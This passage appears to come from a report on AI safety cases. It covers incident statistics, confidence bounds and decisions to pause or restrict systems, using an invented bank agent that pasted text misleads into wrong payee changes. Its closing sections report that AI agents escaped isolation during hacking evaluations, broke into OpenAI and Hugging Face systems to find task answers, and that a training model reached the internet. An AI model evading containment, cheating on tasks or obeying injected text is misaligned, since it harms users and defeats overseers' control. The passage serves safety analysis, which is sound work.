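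Adding old results to new ones also assumes that testing resembled real use, as Denney and Pai acknowledge. The bank's tests did not, because the main cause of wrong changes could not occur in its simulated sessions. If the bank combined its 300,000 clean simulated sessions with the live ones, the rate of unauthorised changes would seem to improve from 1 in 333,000 to 1 in 383,000.

### Deciding what has to change

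When a claim is false, the bank can change the safeguard until the claim becomes true, or replace the claim with a weaker one. Weakening a claim is honest only if the rest of the argument still works. Suppose the bank now claims that customers stop 80% of wrong changes. To keep unauthorised changes below 20 in 2 million sessions, the agent must propose fewer than 100 wrong changes, or fewer than 1 per 20,000 sessions. The safety case now needs a claim about how often the agent proposes wrong changes, which it did not need before, and the bank has to find evidence for it. The bank should also test both figures on the second month's sessions, because a claim written to fit the first month's results will agree with them.

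When real use differs from the tests, the bank can narrow the permitted use or gather new evidence. It could stop the agent from proposing account changes in any session with pasted text, which would bring the permitted use closer to what the tests covered. This is quicker but makes the agent less helpful to customers with a legitimate reason to paste something, such as a new payee's details. The bank could instead run simulations with realistic pasted text to measure how often the agent makes mistakes, which takes longer.

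Evidence found to be unreliable has to come out of the argument until someone has checked or replaced it. The claim it supported can keep its wording in the meantime, but it counts as unsupported. If the bank finds that it has been missing unauthorised changes, it also has to recalculate every figure based on the count of six, including the 83%.

Changing a safeguard can make previously sound evidence out of date. For example, adding labels to pasted text changes what the language model reads, so results from the unlabelled version may no longer apply, even to sessions where nothing went wrong. Engineers therefore have to look for claims affected by the repair as well as those affected by the incident.

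The bank may also decide that a defeater is real but too small to need action. It should then record who decided this, why, and what new information would make it reconsider. It could not reasonably call the defeater too small in the case of pasted text, which caused most of the known wrong changes. If a threshold is breached, the bank should not move it without a reason that would have been convincing before the breach.

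### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

All these rules depend on people being willing to find fault with their own safety case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format discourages this, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do when they search for hazards.

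The best-known example of what worries her is the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found it full of errors. He said that many people had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and that this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

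The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. The Nimrod could not refuel in the air until 1982, so some of the record came from aircraft without the equipment that probably contributed to the fire. This is an undercutting defeater, much like the bank's pasted text. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, but it did not lead anyone to find the danger.

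Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", a name meant to remind authors to look for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases by arguing that "paper safety", a case written only to confirm a decision, is a misuse of the method. They make the same reply to Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence.

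This reply is reasonable as a description of good practice, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson. The Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to be a serious search for hazards. If people under pressure tend to write safety cases that set out to confirm a system is safe, saying that they should have searched for hazards doesn't help much.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who designed Assurance 2.0, accept more of Leveson's criticism. Their 2020 paper treats confirmation bias as a natural concern with safety cases and suggests asking a separate team to write a "countercase", which argues that the top claim is false. The second team has the easier task, because one strong defeater is enough. Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders to attack the case, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. These proposals build Leveson's approach into the safety case, but no controlled comparison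 has yet shown that they reduce the bias.

Continual revision helps most when the safety case includes a threshold chosen before any results came in. The bank's staff may have been sure that customers read the confirmation screen, but they had written down a threshold of 99% and cannot argue that 83% meets it. Revision helps much less with things nobody thought to measure. Before release, the bank had no threshold for pasted text, and if the customer on day 19 had tapped "confirm" out of habit, the bank might have treated the plumber's new account number as an ordinary change.

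Revising the case could even make the bias worse. Each month without a serious accident adds to a service record like the one that reassured people about the Nimrod, and a team that updates its case monthly can come to treat the updates as proof that it is vigilant. The bank could guard against this by requiring every revision to include the strongest remaining reason to think the top claim is false, written by someone outside the team.

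## What incident counts can and cannot show

The invented bank's top claim is now unsupported, but the six known unauthorised changes are still well below the 20 the claim allows. If the count alone could show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the bank would not need its argument about the confirmation step. The engineers therefore have to work out how far luck, missed events and changing use could make the count misleading.

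### Upper bounds on a rate

The simplest case is a test with no events. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because a clean test would be even less likely at any higher rate. The bound is about 3/n, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. For the bank's 300,000 simulated sessions, it is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000, so the test was only just large enough to support the top claim. A single unauthorised change would have raised the bound to about 1 in 63,000.

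A 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test with this few failures would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what people believed before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence have very different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

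For a count above zero, the engineers use the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when independent events occur at a constant average rate. They find the average at which six or fewer events would have only a 5% chance, which is 11.8. The upper bound is therefore 11.8 unauthorised changes in 2 million sessions, or 5.9 per million. The top claim allows 10 per million. If the true rate were 10 per million, the bank would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing six or fewer changes. On this calculation, the count seems to confirm the claim.

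### Events that nobody detected

The bound covers only the events that the bank detected. Suppose the engineers plant 40 unauthorised changes in a copy of the logs and the reviewers find only 20. If the bank also misses half of the real unauthorised changes, the upper bound doubles to 11.8 per million, which is above the limit.

The best estimate would then be 12 unauthorised changes, or 6 per million, so the top claim may well be true, but the bank could no longer use the count to show this. With only 40 planted cases in the test, the true detection rate could also be as low as 36%, which would raise the bound to about 16 per million. The planted cases may also be too easy, because engineers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and reviewers are probably looking for the same ones.

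Missed events would also make the confirmation step look better than it is. If there were really 12 unauthorised changes, customers would have stopped 30 of 42 wrong changes, or 71%. The engineers' earlier estimate for pasted text suggested that few events were missed, but it was based on small samples and is too rough to rule out another six.

### Rates by type of use

The overall rate also averages over very different kinds of session. The engineers find that all six unauthorised changes happened in the 20,000 sessions with pasted text. If pasted text made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in a trillion.

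| Sessions at the invented bank | Number | Unauthorised changes | Rate per million | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pasted text | 20,000 | 6 | 300 | 592 |
| Without pasted text | 1,980,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| All | 2,000,000 | 6 | 3 | 5.9 |

The rate of unauthorised changes in sessions with pasted text is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the limit in the top claim. The overall rate stays within the limit only because few customers paste anything. If pasted text grew from 1% to 10% of sessions, the bank should expect 60 unauthorised changes in 2 million sessions, three times the limit, even if the agent were no worse.

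At the observed rate, the top claim fails once more than 3.3% of sessions contain pasted text. The bank's earlier figure of 3.8% assumed that customers stop the same share of wrong changes in every kind of session, but they stopped only 24 of 30, or 80%, in sessions with pasted text. If the true rate is near its upper bound, the claim could fail at 1.7%, so the alarm the bank had planned to set at 2% may come too late.

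Other fields also separate rates by situation. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in autonomous systems, keeps a separate failure probability for each type of situation and updates it as evidence arrives. Denney and Pai also set separate limits for different operating conditions in their taxiing aircraft example. Their overall target is at most one runway excursion per million taxi operations, but they allow one excursion in 100,000 for conditions that account for 10% of operations. If nine other sets of conditions of the same size had the same allowance, the aircraft could leave the runway ten times in a million operations, exceeding the overall target without breaching any single limit. The bank can avoid this problem by dividing its allowance of 20 unauthorised changes, for instance into 15 for sessions with pasted text and five for the rest.

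Splitting the data leaves fewer events in each group, which makes each group's rate less certain. Some groups will also look bad by chance. If the engineers test a hundred ways of dividing the sessions that have no real connection to the incident rate, about five will still seem unusual by the common 5% standard. They can check a suspicious group against the next month's sessions, which were not used to identify it.

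### Near misses as tests of a safeguard

Near misses provide evidence about the confirmation step that a count of unauthorised changes cannot. Each of the 36 wrong changes tested the step, which failed six times, and the bank has already ruled out bad luck as the explanation for those failures. The step probably catches between 70% and 92% of wrong changes, since a true share outside that range would make a result like this unlikely.

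It takes far more tests to support a claim of 99% than to refute it. By the 3/n rule, customers would have to stop about 300 wrong changes in a row to support the claim, which would take more than eight months at 36 a month. If the bank reduces the agent's mistakes, evidence about the confirmation step will arrive even more slowly.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar problem, because reactor core damage is too rare for a count of such accidents to be informative. Since 1979, it has studied lesser events and calculated how close each came to causing core damage. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen every event report that plants must submit, then analyse the ones that might matter. If an event, such as a loss of outside power, could have started an accident, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow, given any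 equipment that also failed. If equipment was faulty but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault that raised the probability by at least 1 in a million is a "precursor", and one that raised it by at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor, which NRC reports to Congress.

In 2024, the NRC listed a precursor at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, where a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator. The condition lasted 195 days, and the NRC rated it "white", meaning that it raised the probability of core damage by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. A count of accidents would not have included it.

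The bank could treat faults in its safeguards the same way. Suppose a software error hides the new account number on the confirmation screen for three hours, during 10,000 sessions. At the first month's rate, the agent would propose an average of 0.18 wrong changes in those sessions. A working screen would let 0.03 of them through, but the faulty one might let through all 0.18. The fault could therefore add up to 0.15 expected unauthorised changes, about as many as the bank normally has in 18 hours, even though it probably harmed nobody.

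The NRC can make these calculations because it has a detailed risk model of each plant. The bank has only rough rates from one month, so its answers would be much less reliable. The bank also has little shared practice to copy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but they find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

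### Kinds of failure not yet seen

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Suppose the bank sorts its 36 wrong changes by cause and finds four causes that each appear only once. The chance that the next wrong change will have a new cause is then about 4/36, or 11%.

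This works because any of the 36 events could have come last. Four of them are the only event of their type, so each of those four would have been a new type if it had come last. The chance that the next event is a new type should therefore be about 4 in 36. If the agent makes another 36 wrong changes next month, the bank should expect up to four new types.

Four is a small number, so the true chance could easily be half or double the estimate. The calculation also assumes that events are independent and that the same causes continue to operate in the same proportions. The estimate leaves out any type of event that the bank never notices. It also depends on how finely staff divide the events. If they put everything involving pasted text into one type, they will probably find fewer single cases than if they separate invoices, emails and web pages. The estimate doesn't measure how much harm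 a new type might do.

### Why a count can rise or fall

Suppose the bank finds 12 unauthorised changes in the second month, up from six in the first, in another 2 million sessions. If the true rate had not changed, the chance of at least 12 of the 18 changes falling in the second month would be about 1 in 8. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that the agent has become less safe.

The bank at least knows how many sessions it had, but for most public reports of AI harm, nobody knows how much the systems were used. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) points out that if reports double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be detecting more failures, reporting more of them, or using AI more. Santoro thinks self-driving cars largely avoid this problem because regulators can compare crashes with miles driven.

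Even an organisation with good records has to choose its measure of exposure. In healthcare, Santoro considers counting every output of an AI system, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, or every patient encounter in which it is active. The same harms produce a different rate with each measure. The bank counts sessions, which could mislead it if the app began opening a session whenever a customer logged in. The number of sessions might double, halving the rate of unauthorised changes with no improvement in safety. Counting only the sessions in which the agent proposes a change would give a steadier rate.

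A change in reporting can have a similar effect. If the bank adds a button labelled "I didn't ask for this", the count will probably rise because customers find it easier to complain. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a change in people's willingness to report could noticeably alter the total. To get results it can compare between months, the bank can phone a random sample of customers every month and ask the same questions, though it would need a large sample to find anything as rare as an unauthorised change.

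### Events that are not independent

The upper bound of 5.9 per million assumes that the six unauthorised changes were independent. If they came from only two faulty updates to an invoice app, each affecting three customers, the bank has only two independent events. The 95% upper bound for a count of two is 6.3, and 6.3 updates affecting three customers each would produce 18.9 unauthorised changes, or 9.4 per million. The observed rate is the same, but the upper bound is now only just inside the limit.

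Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. The bank can do both. It should count every affected customer when measuring harm, and group events with a shared cause when estimating the uncertainty in the rate.

Dependence between tests can also make a clean record less reassuring. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the worst case consistent with limited prior beliefs, and finds that confidence in a limit on the failure rate can eventually fall as clean tests accumulate. A very long clean run may mean that the system is reliable or that the tests keep repeating much the same easy case. In the paper's analysis, the problem disappears if the system might be completely free of faults, as a simple reactor shutdown system might be. It would be hard to argue that a language model is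 free of faults.

The bound also assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, but an adaptive attacker can change them. Suppose a criminal gets 10,000 customers to paste a forged invoice, worded so that the agent proposes a new payee 1 time in 5 instead of 1 in 50. The agent would propose 2,000 wrong changes. If customers stopped 80% of them, as they did in the first month's sessions with pasted text, 400 would take effect. The first month's bound allows for only 11.8. The bank should keep a separate record of deliberate attacks and judge its resistance to them partly by how much effort its own testers need to make an attack succeed.

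### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Suppose none of these problems applies, so that tests resemble real use, events are independent and nobody is attacking. Testing would still support only fairly modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior belief about what it was. The chance that the software runs for another t hours without failing is then

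t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without an incident, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. By the same formula, after 300,000 clean simulated sessions, the bank had only a 13% chance of getting through 2 million more without an unauthorised change, even if the simulator was perfect. The six unauthorised changes in the first month should not have surprised anyone who had only the test results.

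Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours for critical aircraft systems. An observer with no prior belief would give the software a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure only after it had already run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but if the copies are in service, passengers are taking the risk while the evidence accumulates.

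Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit on what incident counts can show. In one command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers remove those early and then wait longer for each smaller improvement. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a repaired system needs its own record of running without failure.

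A developer's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next release. If we start with no prior belief about a development method and it succeeds in n out of n independent projects, the estimated chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the bank's supplier has released four model updates and all of them met the bank's limit, the estimated chance that the fifth will meet it is 5/6. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the updates are similar enough to compare.

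Regulators have dealt with this limit in different ways. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western civil aviation regulators accept evidence that developers followed good practice, and do not ask for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. Britain's nuclear regulator does ask for statistical testing, but usually for systems that work alongside other safeguards and so have less extreme targets.

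It is quite feasible to test the bank's limit of 1 in 100,000 sessions, but many claims about highly capable AI would be impractical to test. For example, Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit for mass-casualty events of a one-in-ten-million chance per year. Under the 3/n rule, supporting that limit from operating experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event.

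### Reusing past operation

Developers need other evidence, such as a simple design or a separately checked safety system, to support a strict claim with a feasible amount of testing. Bayesian methods combine that evidence with test results, but they usually require developers to specify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before the tests. Few developers can justify a particular distribution, so many choose one because it makes the mathematics easy. The result may then depend more on that choice than on the tests.

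Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. An assessor states only what the evidence justifies, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then considers every distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If n trials pass without a failure, that worst-case confidence is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

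where p is the limit that the assessor wants to claim, ε is the lower rate that the designers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before the trials, that they achieved it.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how an assessor's prior confidence in a self-driving car changes the number of miles it must drive without a fatality. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe, the ordinary calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver would need only 69 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident of this would need 476 million, so using prior knowledge does not always reduce the testing required.

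The 69-million-mile result assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that the car and its environment stay the same. Above all, it assumes that the assessor can justify the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems without machine learning could justify this confidence, because engineers can check them by conventional methods. An example from Strigini (2025) shows the danger of misplaced confidence. Engineers claim that a system has a 1 in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission, but there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000 per mission, almost all of it from the possibility that the claim is wrong.

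Suppose the bank's assessor had been 90% confident before testing that unauthorised changes occurred in fewer than 1 in 10 million sessions, a rate 100 times lower than the limit. About 75,000 clean sessions would then have been enough to support the top claim with 95% confidence, and the bank had 300,000. But after the six unauthorised changes in service, the worst-case confidence falls below 1%.

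This result looks odd because six events in 2 million sessions are well within the limit by the ordinary calculation. It arises because the assessor specified only how likely the rate was to be below 1 in 10 million. The worst case therefore puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above the limit and none in between, where the observed rate lies. Six events are very unlikely if the rate is 1 in 10 million, so nearly all the probability moves above the limit. The calculation shows that the assessor's original belief was badly wrong and can no longer support the top claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. To get a more useful answer, the assessor would need separate grounds for thinking that the rate was likely to be between 1 in 10 million and the limit.

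A vague log can make a system look safer than a detailed log of the same events would. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. If the log records a failure without its type, enough failure-free operation afterwards can restore the assessor's worst-case confidence. If the log also records the type, that confidence can fall to zero and never recover. The assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor almost never fails in that way, so a single such failure can be decisive evidence of a bad one. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure avoids this result.

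Past operation is weaker evidence about a new version of a system, even if the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. That is more than the 69 million the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its strict target but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. When the bank's supplier updates the language model, the bank will have to decide how sure it is that the new model is no worse, and it can't determine this from a month of good results with the old one.

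Bishop and colleagues limit the claim to a fixed amount of future operation, which makes the problem more manageable. An operator might claim a 90% chance that its fleet will have no accidents caused by the self-driving system over the next year, which needs much less evidence than a claim about a tiny accident rate. As the fleet builds up a clean record, the operator can justify a claim that covers a longer period or more vehicles. The evidence supports a claim about a certain number of miles, and a larger fleet drives those miles sooner. Likewise, if the bank offered the agent to twice as many customers, a claim that covered two months of sessions would cover only one.

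## Deciding whether the system may keep operating

The invented bank needs about a month to label pasted text and test the result, and it has to decide what its agent may do in the meantime. If the agent keeps running as it is, the bank should expect about six more unauthorised account changes that month, and perhaps as many as 12. Switching the agent off would prevent them, but customers would have to do without it in about 2 million sessions, nearly all of which would have gone well.

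### The choices and what favours each

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the restrictions a developer can place on a released model. They range from blocking particular users and capping requests per hour to removing tools, banning high-stakes uses and taking the model off the market. The list applies to models that people use through the developer's service, because a developer can hardly enforce restrictions on a model that others have downloaded. An operator such as the bank has five main choices.

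| Choice | When it makes sense | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | The safety case still holds, and any harm is small and easy to undo | The top claim is unsupported |
| Continue under closer watch | Staff can catch a harmful action before it does lasting damage | Staff would have to act before the customer pays the wrong account |
| Narrow the permitted use | Engineers know which conditions produce the fault and can block them | All six unauthorised changes came from the 1% of sessions with pasted text |
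| Return to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | In reruns, the previous instructions led to almost as many mistakes |
| Suspend | The harm is severe or permanent, or nobody knows the cause | The harm is moderate, and engineers know the main cause |

Severity and reversibility matter most when the operator is unsure about everything else. The bank can correct a wrong address in minutes, but money sent to a stranger may be gone within hours, so the operator should treat payee changes more strictly than address changes.

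The harm a delay can cause depends on how heavily the system is used. The agent handles about 67,000 sessions a day, so about 200,000 sessions would pass between an alert on Friday and a committee discussion on Monday. At the first month's rate, those sessions would include 0.6 unauthorised changes on average, but during an attack with forged invoices they could include hundreds.

A narrow restriction is safe only if the operator has identified the right cause. Blocking only text from the invoice app, for example, would have missed pasted emails. The decision also depends on how long the repair will take, because the operator may be able to tolerate a risk for a day but not for six months.

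Withdrawing a system can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break applications customers have built on a model, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths. They recommend arranging fallback systems in advance and exempting safety-critical customers from some restrictions. Suppose the bank's customers make 100,000 payee changes a month through the agent and would otherwise type the details into an online form. If they mistype an account number once in 10,000 changes, suspending the agent would raise the number of wrong payees from six a month to ten.

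### Triggers and authority

After an incident or near miss, the people deciding whether to stop a system can see the complaints and lost business that stopping it would cause, but can only estimate the harm from continuing. They may then conclude that a threshold they once thought sensible was too strict.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set the triggers for each restriction in advance and to decide who has the authority to act. They suggest automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly. People should also be able to act without a trigger, because some problems won't cross any threshold the developer thought to set.

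The authority to stop a system should be easier to get than the authority to restart it. If a fraud analyst on the bank's night shift suspends the agent by mistake, customers use the online form for a few hours. If the analyst has to wake three executives first, a real attack continues in the meantime. Restarting can wait until someone has read the evidence. The bank should also practise suspending the agent, because permission is of little use to an analyst who doesn't know which system to log in to.

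### The invented bank's decision

The bank blocks account changes in any session with pasted text and leaves the rest of the service running, as one engineer had already proposed in a comment on the defeater card. The chat software records which text a customer has pasted, so the account software can refuse any change the agent proposes in those sessions. Blocking changes in the account software is safer than instructing the model not to propose them, because the model might not follow the instruction. Customers who paste text can still ask questions, and the agent gives them a link to the online form if they want to make an account change.

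The first month's record supports this narrower authorisation. The 1.98 million sessions without pasted text had no known unauthorised changes, so the 95% upper bound on their rate is 1.5 per million sessions, below the limit of 10. If the bank detects only half of such changes, the bound rises to 3 per million. The engineers still have to check this result against the second month's sessions.

The engineers have not yet explained six wrong changes that agents proposed in sessions without pasted text, though customers stopped all six. Payment references also still reach the model without labels. The bank therefore attaches three conditions to the authorisation. It expires after 30 days unless the release body renews it. Staff must investigate every wrong change outside the blocked sessions within a day. The bank also delays the first payment to any payee added through the agent by 24 hours,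 to give customers time to notice a mistake.

The bank also writes down what would make it suspend the agent. It would do so if, even once, a change took effect without the customer's confirmation, the block failed, or somebody tampered with the logs, because the decision to keep the agent running depends on the confirmation, the block and the logs. The bank would also suspend the agent if a criminal found a reliable way to make it propose new payees without using pasted text.

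For ordinary mistakes, the trigger is three unauthorised changes in one week in sessions without pasted text. If the true rate were at its upper bound, the bank would expect 0.7 such changes a week, and the chance of three or more in a week would be about 3%. Three in a week would therefore be strong evidence that the agent is more dangerous than the first month suggested, and that the engineers don't understand why.

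### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Another crew had faced the same fault on that aircraft the day before and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators later found that this crew's log entry omitted important details, including the procedure that saved them, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about it.

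On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for this emergency to the flight manual. Boeing began work on new software. In an analysis dated 3 December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again acted on false sensor readings, killing all 157 people on board.

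The figure of 15 is a projection over several decades for an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service when the projection was made. The US House transportation committee made it public in December 2019. According to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, the analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the new instructions and react correctly within ten seconds, while many alarms were going off.

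A rough calculation helps explain why the FAA might have thought it had time. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft flew during the 132 days between the two crashes, which is less than 145 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another accident in that period was therefore below 2%.

But if one crew in four had reacted wrongly instead of one in 100, and the rest of the analysis was sound, the chance would have been about 30%. There was little evidence that 99% of crews would react correctly. Two Lion Air crews had faced the fault, though without the new instructions, and one had lost the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that was pushing the nose down, as the instructions required, but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand because the aircraft was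 flying too fast. Like the invented bank, the FAA relied on people to correct a machine's mistakes, and nobody had measured how often they would.

The FAA also wrongly put the burden of proof on the case for grounding the aircraft. On 12 March, after several other countries had grounded it, the FAA said it had found no basis for doing the same. It grounded the aircraft the next day, when wreckage and satellite data linked the two crashes. Under a safety case, whoever wants to keep operating a system must show that it is safe enough. The first crash had undermined the case for the aircraft, so the FAA should have asked for evidence that the interim instructions worked.

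### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They exchanged information through an unauthorised message board and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, largely to find answers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the tests ran without many of the protections on released products.

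OpenAI had already interrupted the evaluations once. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought down a shared internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had internet access again, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

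The people who led the July response did not know what the other team had seen in May. They had repaired the service without finding out why it had failed, and their decision to restart relied on that repair. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

After discovering the attack on 19 and 20 July, OpenAI stopped much more. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses, including some in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what happened to the largest run.

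| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Gradually, after a separate review of each workload | New security controls; some workloads needed further changes |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
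| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Work on the Astra model that fell short of a stricter security standard | As each workload moved to a more secure environment | The workload met the standard |

The Astra pause had a different trigger. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's existing safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Because OpenAI had set this threshold in advance, it could act without waiting for Astra to attack anyone.

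The evidence for restarting the largest run is weaker. OpenAI had planned to use the pause for smaller runs that would show how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. When it restarted the largest run, it cited the new requirements. It also published encouraging test results for Astra. In simulated versions of the hardest hacking tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, whereas Astra never did. But the run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, and further training could change that behaviour.

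These pauses applied to research and development, while OpenAI's released products kept running. Tests the company ran after the incident give some support for treating the two differently. In one, ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach. But it did not have these results when it discovered the attack, and even a rate a hundred times lower could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

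OpenAI handled another case more convincingly, because its evidence for restarting the model addressed the same failures that had led it to stop. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

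### The September halt

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days to discover what the agents were doing after they regained internet access.

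Detection had improved, but containment failed again in September, 23 days after the largest run restarted. The escape seems to contradict OpenAI's August description of network controls designed so that one compromised workload could not reach the internet by itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account from November, says the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Although the model had gained only limited access, a wide halt was reasonable because other runs could have relied on the same controls.

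OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a run. Under the rule it announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which the FAA failed to do. IT之家 describes a newer "Control Room" system that stops a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay now comes from people deciding whether to stop, and an agent can do a lot in the 30 minutes they have.

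### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before.

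The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit those flaws, and use models from the current run to attack their own sandboxes. It also wants them to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, set a threshold for this that blocks further progress, and store agents' records where nobody can alter them.

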